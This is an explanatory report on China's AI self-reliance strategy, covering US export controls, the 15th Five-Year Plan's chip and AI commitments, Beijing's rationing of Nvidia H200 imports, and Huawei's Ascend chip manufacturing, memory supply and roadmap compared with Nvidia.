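# China's AI self-reliance strategy and how a slowdown would affect its frontier capability

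## What self-reliance, the frontier and a slowdown mean

China's AI self-reliance strategy is the Chinese government's effort to build an AI industry that no foreign government can shut down. It covers the machines that make chips, the chips, the software that runs on them and the AI models. In April 2026 Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told a conference in Fuzhou that Chinese AI must be able to withstand "any containment or suppression", according to Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026).

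The industry is some way from that goal. Many of China's best developers still train their models on chips from the American company Nvidia and progress partly by following what American developers have already done. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China gets 24 per cent of its AI computing power remotely from data centres abroad and another 22 per cent from smuggled Nvidia chips (reported in Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*). American export controls, which require a licence to supply certain chips, tools and computing services, threaten both sources.

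A foreign government can switch off an AI service. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Department of Commerce ordered the American developer Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down worldwide. Companies and public bodies in countries allied with the United States lost access without notice.

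### Basic terms

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the model in two stages. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), pretraining builds a model's basic capabilities and takes a great deal of processing power, and post-training then refines how the model performs particular tasks. Inference means running the finished model for users, so a popular model needs chips long after its training has ended.

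Compute is the processing power used for training and inference. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of calculations at once, such as Nvidia's H200 or the Ascend series from the Chinese company Huawei.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best capability that exists at a given date, so a model can fall behind the frontier without getting worse if others improve. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run or modify it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Most leading American models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters and sells access. A developer can withdraw access to a closed model but cannot take back downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

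### The layers of an AI system

Engineers describe an AI system as a stack, in which each layer needs the ones beneath it. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China's position in each layer with that of the United States and its partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU countries. Most of the comparisons below come from that study.

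**Chipmaking tools** are the machines that print, etch and coat the patterns on a chip. The finest patterns call for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which China cannot buy. Dutch, Japanese and American companies lead the chipmaking tool industry, and foreign suppliers still hold about three quarters of the Chinese market.

An **AI accelerator** pairs a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory beside the processor that feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Nvidia leads in chip design, Taiwan's TSMC leads in manufacturing, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung control roughly 85 per cent of the HBM market.

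**Data centres and power** turn individual chips into usable compute. The United States leads in data centres, and its companies spent about ten times as much on them as Chinese companies did in 2025. China leads in electricity. Goujon and colleagues project that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity to run 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than double the American figure. The advantage is smaller with Chinese hardware, because Huawei's flagship system with Ascend 910C chips uses 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same computing power. With the Huawei system, 280 gigawatts would provide only as much computing power as about 110 gigawatts with the Nvidia system.

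**Programming software** lets people who build models use the chips. Nvidia's CUDA platform lets programmers write code for its chips and move that code between them, and frameworks such as PyTorch provide ready-made tools for designing and training models. Software of American origin leads in both categories, though Huawei offers a rival to CUDA called CANN. Developers who switch to Huawei's chips have to rework code and habits built around CUDA. One researcher estimated that this adds 50 per cent or more to the time and expense of each project, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post. The figure surely varies between developers.

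Most public comparisons concern the **model** layer, where American developers lead. Late in 2026, the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

**Applications** are the products that people and companies use, from chatbots to factory software. American platforms lead worldwide, while Chinese applications have most of their users in China and some emerging markets.

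A shortage low in the AI stack causes shortages higher up. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, described one such chain to a US House committee. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of each good one. With fewer good chips, Chinese data centres have less compute, so developers can train fewer and smaller models. Demand higher in the stack also affects the layers below. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* points out that better Chinese models increase demand for local data centres, which helps local chip designers.

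### Three meanings of self-reliance

Chinese leaders use "self-reliance" for several aims that a country can reach separately.

One meaning of self-reliance is full domestic production, in which Chinese suppliers provide every layer. *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025) defines self-sufficiency this way, requiring China to produce the models, the software frameworks and the chips. Ding's call for "full-chain breakthroughs" fits this meaning. So does the current five-year plan's goal of "self-reliant, controllable" inputs, which Martin Chorzempa identifies in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

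Self-reliance can also mean having a usable fallback. In this sense, China can keep buying foreign goods as long as its own are good enough and plentiful enough to carry on with if the foreign supply stops. Creative Strategies argues that this is all China needs. It says Chinese chips may never match Nvidia's and do not have to, as long as China has enough local compute to keep AI work moving.

The most ambitious meaning of self-reliance is world leadership. China's first national AI strategy, published in 2017, set out steps for the country to become a "major AI innovation center in the world".

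DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, shows how a fallback can exist without full domestic production or leadership. Chang and colleagues reported in July 2025 that a full version of its model could run on chips from four Chinese designers: Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and Kunlun. An operator who lost access to Nvidia chips could therefore have kept the model in service. But this was not full domestic production, because those designers relied on Western design software and a chip architecture from the British company ARM, and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips depend heavily on foreign tools. It was not leadership either, since DeepSeek had judged Huawei's best chip of the time inadequate for training.

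The fallback is limited because the ability to run an existing model is worth much less to a developer who wants to train the next one. In November 2026 the Chinese company SenseTime released a model that more than ten domestic chipmakers had adapted to their hardware by launch day, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026). Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in good news about Chinese chips, and its account concerns running the model on those chips, so it does not establish that they could have trained a frontier model. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

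The distinction between the three meanings also matters when interpreting statistics. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites a forecast by the bank UBS that Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. A rising share is evidence of more domestic production, but weaker evidence of an adequate fallback, since the share would also rise if imports collapsed and Chinese factories made no more chips than before.

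### Why "dependent" and "behind" are different conditions

A country is dependent if someone outside it can take away something its AI industry needs. It is behind if its best models reach a given level later than another country's. The two often occur together, as they do in China, but a country can be dependent without being behind, or behind without being dependent.

The United States is ahead, but it depends on other countries. Goujon and colleagues use market shares to rate each layer from 0 to 4. In semiconductors, which covers tools, materials and manufacturing, the United States scores 0.7 on its own, barely more than China's 0.6, while its partners score 2.5. American companies design the leading accelerators but rely on factories and specialised suppliers in Asia and Europe to produce them. They also rely on China, the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic raw materials.

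Huawei's software framework MindSpore is the opposite case, independent but behind. Chinese developers can use it whatever Washington decides, but few had adopted it. When Chang and colleagues searched Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, they found 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for the rival frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow. Both rivals originated in American companies, but they are open source under permissive licences, and Chang and colleagues think it unlikely that the US government could cut China off from them. The danger of relying on a foreign technology therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can withdraw it.

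A developer can also rely on foreign technology and be nearly level with the frontier, but its test scores don't measure how vulnerable it is to losing that technology. Moonshot's Kimi is the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, and Triolo says Moonshot is among the Chinese developers that rely more heavily on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. VOA reported that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, losing all of that computing power could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

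China's dependence on American AI progress is harder to see than its dependence on chips. A developer behind the leader can move faster or more cheaply because the leader went first. This advantage is called drafting, after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. One form of it is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to an estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind without drafting. This suggests that drafting shortens the lag by roughly seven months.

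Reducing dependence can lengthen the lag, at least for a time. A developer that leaves CUDA for Huawei's chips spends months of engineering work getting back to where it was with Nvidia's. The Chinese government appears willing to accept some of that delay. Although its companies were short of compute, it withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips to enter the mainland from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from*.

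### Three kinds of slowdown

"Slowdown" can refer to three quite different events, and each changes something else in the relation between the two countries.

**Restrictions imposed on China** deprive Chinese developers of inputs without slowing American developers. In the latest, the United States began on 19 November 2026 to require licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. American developers' own measures against distillation also hold back Chinese developers. Chan told VOA that these measures have the nearer-term effect because they disrupt post-training, whereas limits on remote computing affect the large pretraining runs behind a developer's flagship models. Such restrictions can both lengthen China's lag and strengthen its drive for independence. The Straits Times describes home-grown chips turning from a back-up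 plan into a priority for Chinese companies.

**If only American developers slowed down**, Chinese developers would be free to continue. ChinaTalk distinguishes two versions of such a slowdown. In the first, American companies accept limits on what goes into their research, such as the amount of compute or the use of AI to automate AI development. This is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it. In the second, companies hold finished models back longer for testing but keep building the next ones at the usual speed. This is not pacing, because capability keeps growing inside the companies, but it does reduce the supply of new models that Chinese developers can learn from.

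People disagree about how far American companies can slow down unilaterally without falling behind China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. This limit depends on Chinese developers maintaining their pace when the companies ahead of them slow down. ChinaTalk doubts that they would, because they gain so much from drafting behind those companies and are so short of chips.

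**Both countries slowing down or pausing** could mean pacing their development together or agreeing on a pause, which would temporarily stop the training of models above a certain level. Goujon and colleagues see a shared fear of AI-driven cyberattacks pushing Washington and Beijing towards a common framework for controlling who gets access to frontier models. Such a framework would not count as a joint slowdown here, because rules on access and release can leave training unchanged.

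Governments can also combine these. Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should first tighten export controls and act against distillation, because a larger lead would make it more comfortable with pacing. None had a clear answer when she asked how large the lead would have to be.

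## The state's goals and the tools it uses

China's leaders wanted to lead the world in chips and AI well before they feared losing access to foreign technology. In 2014 the government set a goal for China to become a global leader in every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030, according to Chan's testimony to Congress. Chan describes the national AI plan that followed in 2017 as a programme for using AI in fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and government services.

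Two rounds of American controls then made security of supply more urgent, according to Chan. The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using TSMC's factories and blocked sales of EUV machines to China. In October 2022 and again in 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools. Chinese officials worry about such "chokepoints", technologies that a few foreign suppliers control and can withhold. Chan says they responded by seeking self-sufficiency across the entire chip supply chain as well as in chip production.

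The five-year plans, which set priorities for the whole government, reflect this change. Officials drafted the 2021–2025 plan before the generative AI boom and most of the controls. Paul Triolo notes in DigiChina's forum on the new plan that the old one treated chips and AI as part of ordinary industrial upgrading. In the same forum, Martin Chorzempa counts six mentions of AI in the old plan and 52 in the new one.

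The Communist Party's Central Committee adopted its proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026–2030, at its fourth plenum on 23 October 2025. The proposal calls on China to break through bottlenecks and "seize the strategic initiative" amid fierce international competition, in CSET's translation, *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the leadership had put AI at the centre of its strategy for modernising industry. The national legislature approved the detailed plan on 12 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

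### What the 15th Five-Year Plan asks for

The plan covers almost every area of government, and its passages on AI are scattered over several chapters. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a full English translation, contains these main commitments:

- **Chips:** better advanced manufacturing, domestic tools and materials, high-performance processors and high-density memory. Planners also want progress in 3D integration, which stacks parts of a chip on top of one another.
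- **Software:** dependable basic software for AI chips, within an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software.
- **Models:** improved architectures (the internal designs of models) and more efficient methods of training and inference. Model developers, chip designers, cloud companies and users are to work on these together.
- **Computing networks:** clusters of data centres at national hubs, and a nationwide system to monitor computing power and direct work to where there is capacity. For "ultra-large-scale" clusters, the government promises only feasibility studies.
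- **General AI:** a brief commitment to explore ways of reaching it.

The plan contains few numbers for measuring progress. None of its 20 headline indicators directly measures domestic chips, computing power or AI models. The closest are targets to increase national research spending by more than 7 per cent a year and to raise core digital industries' share of GDP from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent. Both are "anticipatory", a weaker category than the "binding" targets for areas such as grain and energy.

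The government uses stronger wording on methods, promising "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, basic software and other technologies, but it doesn't say what those measures are. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* draws on an accompanying article in *Study Times*, the journal of the Communist Party's main training school. That article gives the American and European chip acts as examples of unconventional policy because they rely on legislation, large subsidies and local production requirements. Trivium China interprets this as permission for Chinese officials to move faster and use a wider range of tools.

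### Subsidies, funds and loans

The most direct tool is money for chip companies. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati's analysis for the German think tank MERICS, cites a Bloomberg report that the government planned up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in additional subsidies for the semiconductor industry. Arcesati wrote before the legislature approved the five-year plan. Trivium China examined the plan and the budget documents issued with it, and found no explicit call for a massive new subsidy programme. The figure is therefore best treated as a reported upper limit that no published budget confirms.

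Some of the support comes as investment or credit. Chan mentions a new $138 billion national venture capital guidance fund, though it also invests in other fields such as robotics. Chinese banks have also increased their lending, and Triolo reported in March 2026 that some major banks were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30 per cent. The government designated semiconductors a "pillar industry" that year, which Trivium China expects to bring chipmakers cheap credit and favourable regulation on top of subsidies.

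Under the five-year plan, officials can choose whom to fund by opening a research project to competition or by having several teams compete to solve the same problem. They also intend to try prizes and subsidies paid only after a project produces results. These methods should reduce the risk of paying for failure, but a company that is paid only after it succeeds needs other money to survive until then.

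Kendra Schaefer, Trivium China's head of technology research, argues in the DigiChina forum that advanced chipmaking in China is now an engineering problem and that the state can do little more to speed it up. She thinks policymakers will have to wait for companies such as the contract chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker CXMT to make progress. Chan is more optimistic about the long-term effect of state support, partly because it also goes to companies that make chipmaking tools. He still expects production capacity for advanced chips to be China's main bottleneck in the near term.

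### Procurement and subsidised computing

Subsidies help companies make chips, but chipmakers also need customers, and the government can be one by buying chips itself. In DigiChina's forum, Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, describes a Finance Ministry proposal to count domestic products as 20 per cent cheaper when officials compare bids. A domestic bid of 125 million yuan would then tie with a foreign bid of 100 million.

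The government bans state-funded data centres from using foreign AI accelerators, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Such a ban guarantees domestic chipmakers some sales even when their products are worse, but the data centres then have to cope with the chips' shortcomings.

Public contracts also influence companies that build models. Sun says Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the five-year plan was final. By then, compatibility with domestic hardware had become a practical requirement for winning large public-sector contracts. He concludes that the state makes it profitable for companies to follow its priorities rather than ordering them to adopt particular chips. That seems right for most private companies, but the state does ban foreign accelerators in the data centres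 it funds.

Some public institutions still buy American chips despite the state's preference for domestic ones. Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found universities and research institutions buying restricted Nvidia chips or renting access to them through local suppliers. One was Northwestern Polytechnical University, which bought two H200 chips for 874,700 yuan in October 2026 and signed five contracts that year to rent computing power from Chinese companies (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*). The records don't show how common such purchases are.

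Cheap electricity is another incentive. Sun reports that subsidies have cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. That offsets most of the cost of Huawei's heavier energy use. Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy per unit of computing as Nvidia's, so even at half the price, its operator would pay about 25 per cent more for power than an Nvidia operator paying the full price.

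The government also wants to subsidise users of computing power. Under the five-year plan, public bodies will buy or lease computing services, and officials will try to reduce the cost for small and medium-sized companies. The planned national network would help by sending work to data centres with spare capacity. Schaefer thinks state action makes sense here because officials can organise data centres more easily than they can speed up chip research.

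Earlier government targets caused some of the waste that the network is supposed to reduce. Schaefer says local governments raced to build data centres to meet official goals, often without checking whether the local grid could supply them or anyone needed them. Many state companies and agencies also run their own small computing facilities instead of renting from large cloud providers. According to figures she cites from a Chinese state-backed think tank, about 28 per cent of potential users in China have adopted cloud services, compared with about 60 per cent in the United States. This has left many scattered data centres competing for scarce AI chips. Planners now want central control over where new centres go and a shift to public cloud services.

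### The AI Plus programme

AI Plus is the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services. Under its August 2025 action plan, AI devices, agents and applications are to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and to be in use everywhere by 2035. Arcesati describes these figures as signals to party officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. She says ministries and provinces then publish more detailed plans for their own sectors and regions.

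The 15th Five-Year Plan divides AI Plus into science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. In industry, companies are to use AI in design, testing, production and operations, and the government plans test centres where they can try out applications. For consumers, it added AI-powered devices to its 2026 subsidies. It also wants to assemble high-quality datasets for fields such as energy, healthcare and finance. Trivium China thinks this could help Chinese developers considerably, because the state holds a lot of data that private companies can't easily get.

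AI Plus is indirectly connected with self-reliance. Wider use of AI increases demand for inference, which officials want to run on Chinese chips. Planners also expect developers to learn from widely used applications how to improve their models. But wider use would not make China more independent if companies met the extra demand with foreign chips, so the effect of AI Plus depends on the rules for buying hardware.

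Arcesati doubts that adoption figures will show whether the programme is working. Local governments with little money are joining in, and many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. She suggests measuring output per worker in each industry, because a factory can install many robots without becoming more productive.

### How Beijing controls purchases of Nvidia chips

Since December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, the Chinese government has been the main obstacle to large imports. Officials feared that large numbers of American processors would hold back domestic chipmakers. They also cited cybersecurity, and had summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip. In May 2026 Nvidia's chief financial officer said the company had still earned nothing from the H200 in China.

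Demand then led officials to relent a little. In July they told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many chips it needed and why, and the total for all buyers could be below 200,000. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw the decision as temporary relief for developers short of training chips and did not think Beijing had given up on self-sufficiency.

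The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main planning agency, decides on each chip purchase separately. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep most of those outside the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong.

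Hong Kong's data centres don't have enough power to run 500,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware calculates that the chips would need about 625 megawatts, while the city's 47 data centres have about 581 megawatts in total. A new cluster of data centres isn't due to open until 2029. Whatever officials intended, sending buyers to Hong Kong has had much the same effect as refusing them. Large numbers of H200s were still in storage there in November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

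Arcesati sees a "mix-and-match" strategy behind this policy. The government allows some foreign chips for the most demanding work and reserves much of the remaining market for Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The July guidance fits her description because officials offered the H200 for training and wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. This strategy gives domestic chipmakers revenue and experience from work their products can already do, while model developers keep some access to better hardware.

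Foreign chips have been a small part of the mix. CNA reports that several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s in the months before November, whereas a single large data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Domestic suppliers had 10 per cent or less of China's AI chip market before 2023, according to Chan, and about 40 per cent in 2025. American export controls explain part of that rise, so it can't be attributed entirely to Beijing's own restrictions.

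Some companies that can't get an H200 turn to intermediaries rather than buy a Chinese chip. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. CNA also cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If those cards arrive and the companies use them for inference, they will take some of the market that officials want for Chinese chipmakers.

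### The dispute over AGI

People who study Chinese AI policy disagree about whether the government is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy, not to build AI with broad, human-like intelligence, which is how Americans usually define AGI. He said the military and security agencies also want AI for their own purposes. Chan acknowledges that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about achieving AGI.

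Trivium China gives more weight to the plan's commitment to explore paths to general AI, which it calls the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. It also considers the wording cautious, and suggests this may be because officials doubt that making current kinds of models larger is the only way to reach AGI, or because they don't want to base national strategy on a disputed concept.

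Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited DigiChina's forum, reads even less into the phrase. She points out that the Chinese term literally means "general-purpose AI", which describes the range of things a system can do without comparing it to a person. The government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI, which suggests to her that officials see it as a longer-term goal. Translations also differ slightly. In EUCLERA's version the government is "actively exploring" general AI, so the tone of a single verb is weak evidence.

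The plan as a whole fits Chan's account better. AI Plus has its own chapter and six programmes, while general AI gets part of one sentence in the chapter on computing and models. But the planners also list a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among their goals for brain science. This supports Trivium China's suggestion that they are keeping other routes to general AI open.

The plan's wording can't settle the question, because either aim would require better chips, software and data centres. How officials ration Nvidia chips is more informative. They said DeepSeek was among the companies that could buy H200s, and its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. The government is evidently willing to help a company with that ambition. But Beijing has kept most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong out of the mainland, though it would have had a strong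 reason to let developers train on them if AGI were its priority.

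## Making AI chips in China

Keeping Nvidia's H200 out of the mainland makes sense for Beijing only if domestic chips can eventually replace it. The main candidate for training is Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026. Huawei says its tests have gone well and expects many Chinese developers to start training models on the chip in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The company also admits that it can't make enough chips to meet demand in China.

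### Designing the chip

A chip starts as a design for one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that a factory cuts from a round wafer. Huawei designs the Ascend series itself, though it still relied on Western design software in 2025.

Huawei's 950 series has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C, its best chip of 2025. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, thinks Huawei made the 950's dies smaller because the chip depends far more on Chinese factories, which would spoil too many large dies. Huawei gave up some processing power as a result, and the 950 scores lower than the 910C on the measure that American export rules use, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025).

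Huawei pairs the same processor with one of two kinds of memory, each suited to a different stage of inference. In the prefill stage, a chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the decode stage, it produces the answer piece by piece and rereads the model's parameters from memory for each piece. The 950PR, meant for prefill, moves 1.6 terabytes a second to and from its memory, while the 950DT, meant for decoding and training, moves 4 terabytes. Epoch AI thinks Huawei split the product to save its best memory for the work that benefits most, because high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

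### Printing the processor without EUV

The contract chipmaker SMIC makes the 950's processor dies on its N+3 process. To print fine patterns without EUV machines, SMIC splits each pattern into several coarser ones and exposes the wafer once for each. The extra exposures take more machine time, and a slight misalignment between exposures can ruin a chip.

Even with repeated exposures, SMIC fits about half as many transistors per unit of area as TSMC. Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips at 224 million. It expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to increase density by only about 20 per cent. Epoch AI expects the twofold difference to last until at least 2030, because TSMC will also improve and China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after that.

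Yield, the share of dies that work, falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei smartphone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those chips worked, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same density of defects. The same formula gives about 18 per cent for a die the size of the 910C's and 35 per cent for one the size of the 950's. The 70 per cent is an assumption, so these aren't SMIC's actual yields. But the comparison explains why Huawei would accept a smaller die, since it would get roughly twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

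Ascend production up to 2025 is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do. According to Epoch AI, Huawei used a shell company in 2024 to buy about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC, in breach of US controls. The Council on Foreign Relations says TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, and that nobody outside the companies knows how many recent Ascend chips contain dies from SMIC. The 950 series is a better test of Chinese manufacturing because SMIC makes it, though still with the help of foreign tools.

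### Finding enough memory

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's AI chip output more than anything else in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and XMC, a smaller company, have only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Their products are about two generations behind the best foreign HBM.

Chinese companies prepared for this shortage by stockpiling. Before American controls on HBM took effect, they bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory, most of which Epoch AI assumes went to Huawei. It expects them to use up the stockpile during 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production that year, 1.5 million chips, shows how much still depends on foreign memory:

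| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that CXMT could supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Only 16 per cent of these chips would have Chinese HBM, and about a third would have foreign HBM. The smuggling figures are especially uncertain. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung chips and calls the result speculative.

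Huawei says it designed the 950's memory itself, but it has released few details about production, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Even with its own design, Huawei still faces the shortage because a factory has to make and stack the memory.

China's supply of HBM should grow quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, though, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory would rise from about three times Huawei's to nine times.

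### Packaging the parts

In the packaging step, a factory mounts the processor dies and memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. China is relatively strong at this step. Foreign chip companies have outsourced packaging for decades to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, which gave those firms experience and scale.

Huawei can't rely on smaller transistors to improve its AI chips. It plans to double performance with each generation, but SMIC's N+4 manufacturing process would provide only a small part of that gain. The rest has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. A bigger package has more parts that can fail, and a single failure may waste several good dies along with scarce memory.

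Beyond 2030, Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, a technique for stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another. The company started with smartphone chips, which are small and run cool, and reports a 54 per cent increase in transistor density for the first chip it folded. It plans to use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030. A large accelerator is much harder to fold because it gives off hundreds of watts of heat and both dies in the stack must work. Nvidia expects to stack processor dies in 2028, on a far denser TSMC process.

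Foreign companies make many of the tools for this kind of stacking, and American export controls don't cover most of those tools. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of machines for bonding dies, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter, though not all of the machines sold to China will go to Huawei's suppliers. The controls do restrict some of the tools that Huawei would need to raise yields and stack three or more layers, so further progress depends partly on American export policy.

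### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

In September 2026 Huawei updated its plans at its annual conference in Shanghai. The table gives peak FP4 speeds in petaflops (PFLOPS), or quadrillions of operations a second. FP4 stores each number in four bits and suits inference best. The Huawei figures come from Tom's Hardware, and those for the 980 are preliminary.

| Chip | Release | FP4 speed | Memory bandwidth |
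|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | 2 PFLOPS | 1.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 2 PFLOPS | 4.0 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 4 PFLOPS | 9.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 8 PFLOPS | 2.4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | 14 PFLOPS | 14.4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 28 PFLOPS | 38.4 TB/s |
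| Nvidia B300 | Already shipping | 13.5 PFLOPS | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia VR200 (Rubin) | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 50 PFLOPS | 22 TB/s |

On these figures, Huawei would match the computing speed of Nvidia's B300 in 2028, but its 2029 chip would still have little more than half the speed of the Nvidia chip due in late 2026. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, where the 960DT would overtake the B300 in early 2027.

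Huawei's updated schedule brings the 960DT forward by three quarters and doubles the planned FP4 speed of the 960PR. Before the update, Epoch AI had projected that Nvidia's best chip would be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, which matches the ratio of the Rubin chip's 35 petaflops for training in FP4 to the 950's 2 petaflops. If the 960DT arrives on time, the ratio will be just under nine.

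Most of the improvement is in low-precision calculations. Developers commonly train in FP8, which uses eight bits for each number, because four-bit calculations can be too imprecise. A year earlier, Converge Digest reported planned speeds for the 970 of 8 petaflops in FP4 and 4 in FP8. The 2026 roadmap raises the FP4 figure to 14 but lowers the FP8 figure to 3.6. Huawei appears to be improving its chips faster for inference than for training.

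### Linking thousands of chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them into systems it calls SuperPods or supernodes. Nvidia's standard system links 72 accelerators in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD can hold up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets. A full Atlas 950 would have about four and a half times the FP4 computing power of a rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin chips, but it would use 114 times as many accelerators.

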